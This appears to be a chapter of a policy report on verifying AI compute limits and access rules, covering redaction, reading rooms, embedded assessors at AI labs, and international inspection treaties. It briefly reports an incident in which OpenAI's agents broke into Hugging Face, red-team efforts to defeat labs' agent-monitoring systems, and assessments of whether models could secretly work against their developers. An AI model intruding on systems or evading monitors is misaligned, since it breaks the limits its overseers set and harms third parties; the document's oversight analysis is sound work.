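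Checks on model access have the same problem. A foreign intelligence service could use a list of the 200 security firms approved for the restricted cyber version to choose which companies to hack. If a public report described the requests that the filter fails on, people would learn to write them.

An inspector can keep most secret evidence from the public by reading the whole log and publishing one sentence about it. The inspector could still leak the evidence, and how much this adds to the existing risk depends on how many people already have access. A team of six inspectors adds 1.2% to the number of possible leakers if 500 employees can read the training code, but 60% if only ten employees can read the weights.

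*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by researchers at the AI policy institute GovAI, suggests that outside evaluators under strict rules could be a smaller risk than employees, who may be free to move straight to a competitor. However, an evaluator who works at several developers in turn could carry ideas between rivals that share no staff.

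Developers also worry that a court could make them disclose assessment documents. Charnock and colleagues cite Capital One, an American bank that a federal court ordered to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. A voluntary system exposes the most cooperative companies to the most legal risk, because developers that refuse an assessment don't create such documents. This is a good argument for making assessments compulsory.

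### Redacted records and reading rooms

The least intrusive method is for the company to black out the sensitive parts of a record and send the rest. For the over-limit run, it could remove the names of experiments and customers from the job log but leave the chip-hours. The inspector could add up the hours but not check whether the jobs marked as customer work were actually done for customers.

Redaction needs no new technology, but the company decides what to hide. The agency can check the company's choices with back-checks like those in Gujarat, by having an official with full access review the hidden material in a random sample of redactions.

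In a supervised reading room, the inspector can see the full record but cannot take it away. Charnock and colleagues describe this arrangement in American patent cases, where one side's experts read the other side's source code on a secured computer in a lawyer's office. Staff log every inspection, and nobody may remove a copy. The European Central Bank's inspectors get a lockable room inside the bank they are inspecting and can read its systems but not change them.

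A reading room makes it hard to copy secrets in bulk, although a reader can still remember an idea. Inspectors can verify what a record contains, and if the company sent the agency a digital fingerprint of the file earlier, they can also verify that nobody has altered the file since. Agencies could use reading rooms now, but they would need to put analysis software on the room's computer, because nobody can read 87 days of logs from 50,000 chips line by line.

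### Managed access

The Chemical Weapons Convention has detailed rules for inspecting places that contain unrelated secrets. Under "managed access", the inspected country may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and have samples tested only for banned chemicals. It may also let inspectors choose a certain number of rooms at random instead of opening them all. If it gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the inspectors in another way.

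In a data centre, the operator could cover screens and any equipment of its own design, then let inspectors count the chips and choose 30 servers to examine. This would hide how the operator has built its system but still reveal most large discrepancies in the chip register. Covers could also hide chips. Inspectors should therefore be able to measure the power going to anything they cannot see, because a covered cabinet that draws 40 kilowatts is almost certainly full of working computers.

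The duty to offer other proof may be the most useful part for AI. A developer that refused to show customers' names, for example, would have to suggest another way to confirm the customers existed, such as a letter from its bank about their payments. Inspectors could use managed access for chip counts today. Governments have used the full chemical weapons procedure only in practice exercises, because no country has ever requested the short-notice inspection it was written for.

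### Instruments that answer yes or no

An instrument can also take a secret measurement and display only whether it passes. Chemical weapons inspectors can set their analysers to identify only the chemicals on an agreed list, so a factory's other products stay secret. From the late 1990s, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency developed instruments to examine sealed containers of plutonium from weapons. The instruments would show a green or red light without revealing the weapon's design. Engineers built and demonstrated prototypes, but no treaty has used them.

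The main difficulty was making an instrument that both sides trusted. The owner of the weapon fears that the instrument secretly records the measurement, and the inspector fears that it always shows green. One solution is to build several identical instruments and let the inspector pick at random one to use and others to take apart. If the owner has rigged five of ten instruments, an inspector who takes apart three has a 92% chance of finding at least one that is rigged.

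To check a compute limit, an inspector could use a short program on the developer's server that adds up the operations in the job log and reports only whether the total exceeds 10²⁶. The inspector would first read the program's code and test it on invented logs with known totals. The inspector would not see the experiments, the customers or the exact total.

The agency should fix the question in advance, because each new question reveals more of the secret. An inspector who could choose a new threshold each time would need only ten answers to learn the total to within a thousandth of the limit. The program is easy to write, but it proves only that the logged figures add up to a lawful total, and the developer may have falsified them. A yes-or-no answer will be much stronger evidence once a tamper-resistant meter in the chip can supply the figures. Until then, the power sensors described earlier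 could be adapted to display only "training" or "not training", which would hide the detailed signal, and any trade secrets in it, from the inspector.

### Protected computing

Inspectors also need to keep their test questions secret, because a developer that knows them can train its model to pass, and questions about biological weapons may themselves be dangerous. Protected computing uses special hardware or cryptography to let a computer process data that its operator cannot read. An inspector can then test a model without seeing the model itself or showing the developer the questions.

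This is already practical for some tests. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a test using a confidential biosecurity benchmark, in which the secure computation took just over a minute. It also quotes three Google DeepMind researchers on a similar arrangement in which "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The researchers expect this confidentiality to matter most for cybersecurity tests and tests by government bodies.

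The result proves how one model answered one set of questions, but an inspector still has to find out whether customers get the same model. Cryptography could in principle also prove how much compute went into a training run without revealing anything else about the run. Producing the proof takes far more computation than the training itself, so this is not yet an option for frontier training runs.

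### Working on the company's machines

The most intrusive method is to let outsiders work inside the company on its computers. They can search its systems, run tests and question staff, while the data stays on devices the company controls. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes one such exercise, held from 21 July to 11 August 2026. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to OpenAI. Both had escorts and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the building.

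Assessors can see and establish more with this method than with the others, because they can follow up anything unexpected. Charnock and colleagues recommend combining access to systems, staff and documents so that assessors can check each against the others. For example, if an engineer mentions a job that does not appear in the log, the assessor can look for it on the servers.

When an inspector uses the company's devices, the company can see what the inspector searches for, so the managers of an over-limit run would know that someone had found it. The company should therefore keep the search logs with a security team that reports to the board and bar the managers under inspection from reading them.

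### The first embedded assessments

An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator who works inside an AI company for a period with some of the access an employee has. In March 2026, METR carried out the first such assessment of a frontier developer, according to Charnock and colleagues. One of its staff spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat part of the system that monitors the company's AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer. The assessor found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic had not known about, and the company fixed one within 24 hours.

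METR and Redwood also investigated the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but OpenAI agreed to two more visits, for a total of six days. They could not question the model involved or examine the relevant infrastructure data directly. There was so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones quotes Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers, as saying that the agents' output was "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

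These early assessments show that outsiders can find problems a developer missed. They also suggest that an inspector needs access and enough time and people to get through the evidence.

### The September pledges and Accenture

Engadget's *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations* reports that on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for all frontier companies to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". He committed Anthropic to doing so whether or not others did. Evaluators would get desks, company laptops and permissions similar to those of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge the same day.

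Six days later, Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would provide evaluators, led by its AI business, Faculty. Anthropic wrote in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that these evaluators would test models and safeguards. It added that embedded evaluators in general could follow decisions, talk directly to employees and verify that a company keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Many details were unsettled, and Anthropic noted that no standards existed for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

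Anthropic supports pooled or government funding in the long term but pays Accenture directly, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter setting out minimum conditions for an evaluator to be independent, including having no other significant business with frontier AI companies.

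Accenture probably fails that test. Anthropic (2025) had already announced a joint business group with Accenture to sell its Claude models to companies, and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use them. Accenture therefore has a commercial interest in Claude's reputation as well as in the evaluation fee.

Anthropic was also talking to METR, which would use its own funding. METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, but critics such as David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's staff and investors. The arrangement with Accenture is not exclusive, and ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Anthropic expects developers to work with several evaluators at once. That should help, since an evaluator with different funders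 and personal ties may notice what another has missed or played down.

### The October dismissals

Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's main technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. In a statement on 1 October, OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026).

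The researchers gave a different account a week later. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him, only verbally and without details, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR. He replied that "talking to METR was my job", in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his repeated warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI had told him that he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied.

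The three fired researchers wrote to OpenAI's safety committees that Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Geo News' *OpenAI says it has fired three researchers for violating sensitive information policy* (2026) reports that they also denied being the source of a news article about security concerns over OpenAI's latest model. They feared their dismissal would discourage colleagues from speaking freely.

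OpenAI replied on 9 October that its investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the letter described. In its full statement, in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company denied that the decisions were related to raising safety concerns. It added that many of its researchers work productively with outside safety organisations and that it was finalising contracts with assessors.

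OpenAI has kept its evidence private, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. Either way, employees who deal with assessors need to know what they may share. Before an assessment starts, the developer should give them a written list of what they can discuss without permission, and name someone who will answer requests to share anything else within a day. It should promise not to punish anyone for sharing what is on the list. If it removes an assessor's contact person during the assessment or within a year after it, it should explain why in writing to its board and the assessor's organisation. These promises would supplement whistleblower laws, which may not cover an employee who was answering an assessor's questions rather than reporting a violation.

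### OpenAI's agreements of 16 November

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. METR and Apollo Research test models for dangerous behaviour, Transluce studies AI systems and how to evaluate them, and Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

The table compares their terms with Anthropic's. It draws on UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* and on OpenAI's and Apollo's announcements, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes at length in his AI newsletter. A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved partway through training, and alignment is how well a model follows its developer's intentions.

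| Assessor | Time | Subject | Systems and records | Staff | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people for four months | Whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant code and training data, monitoring records | Those OpenAI selects; Apollo may suggest others | Two reports; OpenAI may redact confidential evidence |
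| METR | No length announced | Misbehaviour in one large training run | Samples of checkpoints, training and test outputs, and monitoring records | None specified | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in 2027 | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety documents | Researchers who can provide context | Nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |
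| Goodfire | No length announced | The inside of models during training | Internal models and systems | None specified | Some findings; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |
| Accenture, at Anthropic | Part of a five-year investment | Models, alignment and safeguards | "Comparable to an employee's" | Employees, directly | Rules not yet settled |

Goodfire's role looks more like research for OpenAI than an assessment of it. Zvi compares the role to contract work and cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion but Goodfire turned OpenAI down.

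None of the four assessments would check a compute limit or a list of approved users. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for successful actions, but it will look for the model's misbehaviour and not count the computing operations used. Zvi points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which he considers the main purpose of an embedded evaluator.

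OpenAI linked the agreements to the White House accord described in the first section. It said it had agreed under the accord to independent assessments of its safety controls, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Because the accord is voluntary, the external auditors that the six companies have since promised to hire will see only what their contracts allow. A company might also present several narrow research projects as its independent assessment, even if nobody has examined its controls as a whole. The government should ask each company which controls its auditor examined and what the auditor could not see.

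### Whether this is employee-like access

Many AI safety researchers said that the agreements fell well short of Altman's pledge. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed really able to talk to employees. None could read Slack, which OpenAI's staff use to message each other. If an employee OpenAI had not approved contacted Apollo's team, Apollo would have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

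Mother Jones also reports that OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of an assessor's team. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement.) OpenAI acknowledged that METR's scope was narrower than the one it had proposed in October. METR had suggested that assessors should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. Korbak called the September pledge "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

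OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on assurance, said assessors were getting deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. The company also said assessors could ask to speak to other employees, and that there was a procedure for confirming what they learned informally.

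An assessor can answer a narrow question well without seeing everything an employee sees, though the critics are right that this access falls short of an employee's. Apollo's four months with code, training data and checkpoints should allow more thorough work than METR's six days. For an inspector, the greater problem is that OpenAI chooses which models, periods and people the assessor may examine. An assessor looking for the over-limit run could work thoroughly and still miss it because the run took place in a month outside the chosen period.

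### Minimum terms for access

Charnock and colleagues identify seven questions that every embedded assessment must answer. They wrote mainly about risks from a developer's internal use of AI, but mention protecting weights and complying with limits on the pace of development as possible extensions. The terms below adapt their recommendations to rules on compute and model access. The deadlines in days and hours are suggestions.

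| Question | Minimum term |
|---|---|
| What may assessors examine? | All clusters that could train a model, and every route to a restricted version. The developer may not choose the runs or dates. |
| How do they gather evidence? | They read original records, run their own tests and interview any employee in private. |
| How long do they stay? | Continuously at frontier developers. Elsewhere, until they have answered agreed questions. |
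| When do they check? | Whenever they choose, and within a day of a serious incident or a credible tip. |
| What terms protect each side? | The developer answers requests within two working days, and if it refuses, gives a written reason and offers other evidence. Assessors use company devices, have no other business with the developer and wait a year before joining it or a rival. The developer may not sue them for work within the agreed rules. |
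| What do they publish? | A detailed report every quarter. The developer has ten working days to request redactions, and the assessor decides the wording. |
| Who hears about serious findings? | The agency, within 24 hours, if the developer may have broken the law. Other concerns go to its head of safety, then to its board. |

Assessors with a permanent place in the company can easily make surprise checks, because they already have a badge, a laptop and security approval. A visiting team would have to arrange all three, which would alert the company to the visit. But a permanent team is open to the cultural capture described earlier. Besides rotating assessors where there are enough of them, Charnock and colleagues suggest that the assessors' colleagues outside the developer review the findings. Permanent teams as large as Apollo's at six developers would need 36 people, and few organisations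 have suitable staff.

Some of these terms, especially the duty to report to the agency, would make developers less willing to take part voluntarily. Charnock and colleagues discuss one concession, an exit clause that would let a developer stop publication of the findings while still disclosing that the assessment took place. Developers would use this clause when the findings were worst, which would defeat the purpose of an inspection. A government that wants these terms should write them into a permit or a statute.

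Apollo Research's principles fill some gaps. Its agreement with OpenAI lets OpenAI withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but not because the information is unfavourable. Apollo also bars anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it, and shares sensitive information with as few people as practical. An inspectorate should adopt all of these rules, but it should not accept an intellectual property claim without further explanation. Almost everything in a training log could count as intellectual property, so the developer should have to explain why a reading room or a yes-or-no answer would not protect it.

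Apollo also agreed to publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects the company from gossip and may protect employees from being identified. It also allows OpenAI to keep a true but awkward statement out of the report if no document supports it. However, Apollo can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits the conclusions. An inspector should have that right too, and should be free to pass the unconfirmed statement to the agency.

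### Reporting what an assessor could not see

Readers of a public report need to know what the developer withheld. In the July pilot at OpenAI, METR and Redwood gave the company a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary. CNA reports that the evaluators could not disclose what OpenAI had redacted, although they expected future evaluations to be more transparent. OpenAI said it had since repaired all the vulnerabilities affecting the safeguards it was using, but the evaluators had not verified this. A public report should also state when repairs are unverified, since readers might otherwise assume the evaluators had checked them.

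If a company cannot or will not supply enough evidence, its financial auditor gives a "qualified" opinion that names the gap, or declines to give an opinion if the gap could undermine the accounts as a whole. AI assessors could use the same grades. For each question, they should publish what they asked for, what they received, the developer's reason for withholding the rest and how the gap affects the answer. They can usually do this without revealing the secret. For example, they can say that the developer withheld one customer's records but leave out the customer's name.

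An assessor can sometimes reach a firm conclusion even when a developer refuses access. Suppose a developer has a permit to train a model with up to 10²⁶ operations over 90 days and has declared three clusters. The assessor sees full logs for two of them, which add up to 5 × 10²⁵ operations, but the developer refuses to open the third because it does classified work. The third cluster has 5,000 chips, each with a maximum speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, so it could have performed at most about 3.9 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days. The total could not exceed 8.9 × 10²⁵, so the assessor can report that the declared clusters stayed within the limit without knowing what the third one did.

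If the two open clusters had used 8 × 10²⁵ operations, the possible total would be about 1.2 × 10²⁶. The assessor should then report that the developer has not shown that it complied, and give the third cluster as the reason. An official with a security clearance could settle the question by reading the missing log and reporting only whether the total was within the limit. The public report should name the agency that made this check, so readers know which part of the conclusion depends on the government's word.

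## Inspecting across borders

An official with a security clearance can settle a dispute between a developer and its own government, but not a dispute between the United States and China over a compute limit they have agreed to. The Chinese government has no reason to trust an American official's account of a classified American cluster. National courts can't settle it either, because an American judge cannot order a search in Shenzhen, and a Chinese ruling that a Chinese company had obeyed the limit would not reassure the American government. The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute between states only if both accept its jurisdiction.

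Governments can learn some things about a rival's AI compute without its permission. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, calls this unilateral verification and gives satellite imagery and intelligence operations as examples. These methods can show the outline of a rival's data centres and power supply, but they can't reliably show what the chips are computing. To learn that, a government needs the rival's cooperation and an inspector both sides accept.

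### Inspectors in arms-control treaties

Governments that sign arms-control treaties can inspect each other, create a new inspection body or borrow an existing one.

The United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other under the INF Treaty of 1987, which banned their intermediate-range missiles. For 13 years, 30 Americans lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors lived beside a plant in Utah. Both teams watched the gates and could weigh, and sometimes X-ray, large vehicles as they left. X-rays were needed because the banned SS-20 missile looked the same from outside as the permitted SS-25, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). The Chemical Weapons Convention created its own body, the OPCW, which has about 100 inspectors. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty uses a body that already existed, the International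 Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which now makes about 3,000 checks a year at more than 1,300 facilities.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues, at Uppsala University, looked for patterns in 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 treaties signed between 1959 and 2015. In treaties between two countries, the inspectors came from the other party in 95% of mechanisms and from an institution in 4.9%. In treaties with more members, institutions supplied the inspectors in 47.4% of mechanisms. These percentages and the total of 99 imply that institutions supplied the inspectors for 3 of 61 bilateral mechanisms and 18 of 38 multilateral ones.

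Two countries can arrange to inspect each other, but 100 countries would need 4,950 separate arrangements to do the same. A neutral body avoids this, and its findings are harder to dismiss as politically motivated.

Institutional inspectors used remote monitoring eight or nine times as often as inspectors sent by another party did. The IAEA, for example, has cameras and seals at nuclear sites, and the body that monitors the nuclear test ban has a network of 337 facilities. Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude that an AI treaty should rely mainly on continuous remote monitoring, with site visits as a backup.

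The data support this only weakly. The comparison covers about 21 institutional mechanisms, and those from the same treaty are not independent. The subject of a treaty may also explain the difference better than the type of inspector. Instruments can detect a nuclear explosion from thousands of kilometres away, but nobody can detect a training run that way.

The sample also provides little information about treaties that states refused to sign or signed without any checks. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), which maintains the database, found that 40% of the weapons regulated in a wider set of 128 agreements had no oversight. The percentages also don't show whether inspectors caught anyone. The test-ban treaty counts as an example of extensive monitoring, but it has never entered into force, so nobody can use its right to inspect a suspicious site.

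Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues used the same database in *Who Watches?* and also found that the number of parties was the main predictor of the type of inspection. They recommend starting with agreements between a government and a laboratory, while preparing a multilateral body for later. Andersson Sundén and colleagues want a new multilateral inspectorate and think bilateral exchanges will not be enough. The treaty data cannot settle this disagreement because they show what governments agreed to, not what worked.

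If the United States and China followed past practice, they would send inspectors to each other, and either could end the arrangement alone. American and Russian inspections under the New START nuclear treaty stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. Brazil and Argentina agreed in 1991 to combine mutual inspection with international inspection. Their joint agency sends Argentine inspectors to Brazilian nuclear sites and Brazilian inspectors to Argentine ones, and the IAEA also inspects those sites.

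### Three proposals for AI

The United States and China are still far from any such agreement. Their leaders agreed in May 2026 to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to the Center for International Security and Strategy's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* points out that in both countries the people with authority are often not the ones who know how to test models. The proposals below assume that the two governments have already decided to restrict AI development and need a way to check each other.

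Whole-Lab Inspection, a proposal from 2026, would put American inspectors inside Chinese AI companies and Chinese inspectors inside American ones. They would walk around offices and data centres, question staff, and have read-only access to messages, work logs, code and records of what the chips are doing. Most of these records already exist, so the scheme could start without new technology, according to the proposal. Inspectors would concentrate on the jobs that use the most compute, and could have AI agents search the rest.

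Such inspectors would probably catch the over-limit run from the earlier example, because the managers would have to keep the run out of every message and code change for four weeks. The proposal includes no staffing figures. At the level suggested earlier for dedicated supervision of six developers, each country would need 108 people who understood AI training, spoke the language and could resist recruitment by the host's intelligence service.

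Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a complete treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The institute believes that AI far more capable than humans would probably cause human extinction. The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the limit in the over-limit example. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both on site. The inspectors could read all the training code and data under supervision but not take any away.

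Within 120 days, every group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be at a declared site. A new technical body would coordinate continuous checks there, using inspectors, cameras, and the power and network measurements described earlier. If the body could not verify what some chips were doing, their operator would have to switch them off. The United States and China would control the treaty through a council on which each had a veto.

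An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appeared on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its drafters say that they are not well versed in international law, that the text is meant as an illustration, and that many of its numbers are guesses.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a permanent international agency, organised like the OPCW. It would collect data on electricity grids, chip exports and cloud use, and any readings operators volunteered. Inspectors would visit the most important sites routinely, and other sites when a state asked or the data showed something unusual.

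This agency might easily miss the over-limit run. The same 50,000 chips draw much the same power on day 87 as on day 57, so remote monitoring would show nothing unusual. Routine visits would probably miss it too. The IAEA makes a little over two checks per facility a year, and at that rate there would be about a 17% chance of a randomly timed visit during the 29 illegal days. The agency would be better at detecting a new cluster than the misuse of a declared one.

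| | Whole-Lab Inspection | Draft superintelligence treaty | Standing agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staffing | American and Chinese inspectors | American and Chinese inspectors, and a new technical body | International inspectors; the proposers leave recruitment open |
| Access | Offices, data centres, messages, code and job records | Declared chip sites; code and data for medium-sized runs | Remote data, then site visits |
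| Trigger | None, because inspectors are always present | Continuous checks, approval before a run, and challenge inspections | Unusual data, a state's request or a routine visit |
| Consequence | Either government could respond with export controls or sabotage | More monitoring, loss of chips or sanctions; force as a last resort | The proposers name none |

### Undeclared and classified sites

An inspector inside a laboratory learns nothing about a secret laboratory elsewhere. Supporters of Whole-Lab Inspection reply that few companies make advanced chips, so governments could compare the makers' sales records with the chips at declared sites. This would reveal a large discrepancy, but even a small one could hide a secret cluster. If the records covered five million chips and 1% were missing, the missing chips could fill the 50,000-chip cluster in the earlier example. Some would have broken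 or been misrecorded, and inspectors could not tell how many. China's own chip industry is also growing, and its records would be harder for outsiders to check.

Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a data centre with 10,000 H100-class chips. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. They estimate that 16 of these chips would take two years to reach the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations. At the same speed, 1,000 chips would take about 12 days and 100 chips about four months. Runs that the treaty prohibits could therefore take place at sites its inspectors might never find.

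The draft partly makes up for this by restricting research into more efficient training and by protecting informants. Scher and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability has fallen to a third each year, so without the research restrictions, smaller and smaller hidden sites would become a concern. But enforcing those restrictions would require governments to check what researchers were thinking about, which is even harder than counting chips. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers whether sites could be hidden underwater, but notes that nobody knows whether operators could build underwater centres large enough to train frontier models.

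A rival may know exactly where a classified site is and still be unable to enter it. The draft treaty would let sensitive sites have more automated instruments and fewer foreign inspectors. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that other members might see this as unfair, and that the best instruments for chips are still years away. Until then, a military data centre would have to admit foreign inspectors or shut down, and few defence ministries would accept either.

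Using a classified cluster's chip count to bound its work, as in the last section, does not help when the limit is this low, because the 5,000 chips in that example could perform 10²⁴ operations in just over two days.

Supporters of Whole-Lab Inspection would treat a refusal to admit inspectors as grounds for pressure, including sabotage. This policy might work against a country with one suspicious building. But the United States and China would both have many classified sites with legitimate uses, so under this policy each could justify attacking the other's sites.

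Harack and colleagues offer a more promising answer. Both governments would install simple verification hardware in their data centres. Another data centre, which they would check jointly, could analyse secret records and release only the result. They judge that governments cannot verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing today but could within about five years of serious effort. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* also suggests neutral data centres that the parties would build and guard together. It reports much less agreement among experts about verification hardware in chips, with estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to total impossibility.

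### Inspectors as spies

Whole-Lab Inspection would give a rival government legal access to a company's unpublished research. Its supporters reply that states can already steal this information by hacking the company or bribing its staff. That may be true with today's security, but theft is slow, incomplete and risky, whereas an inspector could read everything at leisure. Inspectors would also learn which employees were unhappy and which servers were badly protected. At a minimum, the scheme would need to keep model weights out of inspectors' reach.

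The INF precedent is weaker than supporters suggest, because the American inspectors at Votkinsk stayed at the gate and nobody asked to read the Soviet missile designers' messages. The draft treaty would let inspectors see less than Whole-Lab Inspection proposes, but they would still see the code and data for every medium-sized training run, which include a developer's most valuable methods.

The exchange would also be unequal. NIPP (2026), an American defence think tank, argues that China is behind in advanced models and chips and would gain from slowing everyone else down. It expects China to cheat while American courts and agencies hold American companies to the rules. This objection predates AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2023) describes a dispute between people who think arms control restrains the United States more than its adversaries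 and people who value it for transparency and protection against surprise.

Distrust of China is a good reason to reject an agreement without inspection, but it doesn't help much in judging whether inspectors would catch cheating. NIPP's other objection is stronger. NIPP calls it a category error to treat AI like a class of weapons that governments can count and cap, because AI is a general-purpose technology. A warhead has one purpose, while the same chips can train a prohibited model one day and serve customers the next. Uranium is a better comparison, since it also has civilian uses and the IAEA tracks it successfully at declared sites. But a data centre can switch to training just by running a new job, without anything like the conspicuous equipment needed to turn reactor fuel into a bomb.

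### Challenge inspections

A challenge inspection lets treaty members examine a suspected site at short notice. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member may request one, and it goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's 41-member council votes within 12 hours to stop it. Although this rule strongly favours the accuser, no member has ever requested a challenge inspection.

Accusing another state is risky. The accuser may have to reveal how it learned about the site, and if inspectors find nothing, the suspect can claim innocence. The suspect may also retaliate with a request of its own. Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that states do not use challenge inspections against a violator with a powerful patron. Syria, an ally of Russia, joined the convention in 2013. When evidence grew that it was still using chemical weapons, the OPCW sent fact-finding missions, but no state requested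 a challenge inspection.

Scher and colleagues modelled their challenge inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention but reversed its most important rule by requiring the consent of the whole council. The council would at first consist of the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of a secret cluster on its own territory. The inspected country would also have to approve the inspectors. After these approvals, it would have to open the site within 24 hours, and officials could search vehicles leaving the site in the meantime. That is soon enough to stop anyone from removing thousands of chips, but an operator could erase the logs in minutes.

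The draft's rules on force make the veto more dangerous, because a government that suspected a hidden cluster could need its rival's permission to inspect the site but not to attack it. A single member with credible evidence of a serious violation may take "protective actions", including cyberattacks and military strikes, without a council vote. The draft says these should be a last resort after measures such as sanctions, except in emergencies.

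New START had a better rule, which let each side make up to 18 inspections a year at declared bases without accusing the other of anything. The draft treaty already limits challenge inspections to 20 a year in each country. If the United States and China could each use that allowance without a vote, inspections would become routine and a request would no longer be an insult. The limit would also prevent either side from using inspections to harass the other's companies.

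The standing agency would remove the need for an accuser in another way, by sending inspectors automatically whenever its data showed an anomaly. But many of these visits could be false alarms. Suppose the agency monitors 1,000 sites and each lawful site has a 1% chance of a false alarm in any month. It would make about 120 unnecessary visits a year. If one site broke the rules and the system detected it, about ten of the 11 alarms that month would still be false. Governments would press the agency to make the trigger less sensitive, and they would argue over how sensitive it should be instead of whom to accuse. Andersson Sundén and colleagues list this calibration among the problems still to solve.

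Much of the data would also come from the governments under inspection. An agency should therefore treat a missing or late electricity report as an anomaly in itself. Even then, it could not force a government to admit inspectors. When the IAEA demanded a special inspection of North Korea in 1993, North Korea refused and announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The demand did make the refusal public, which gave other governments a reason to act.

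### Who inspects whom

The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and requires all its other members to accept inspection of their nuclear material. India rejected it as discriminatory, built its own weapons and gained influence by doing so. An AI treaty that let the strongest countries inspect everyone else without being inspected themselves could likewise convince other countries that they would gain influence by staying out and building their own advanced AI.

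The draft superintelligence treaty is fairer than that in one respect, because the United States and China would have to admit each other's inspectors. Its other members would have much less power. A company in Brazil would need both American and Chinese signatures for a medium-sized training run, but Brazil would have no inspectors in California. If Brazil complained about an American project, it would be entitled to an acknowledgement within 36 hours and an explanation within five days. After that the complaint would go to the council, where the United States could block any finding against itself.

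Scher and colleagues reply that this reflects who leads in AI, that a small council can decide quickly, and that other powers could join it. They expect reluctant countries to sign in return for security and access to chips, or under threat of sanctions. This may be realistic, but a country that joins under threat has a reason to leave when it gets its own chips. The deal also depends on the countries to which it offers the least. Scher and colleagues expect that a deal between the two powers alone would soon fail, because the next most advanced country would catch up within a couple of years.

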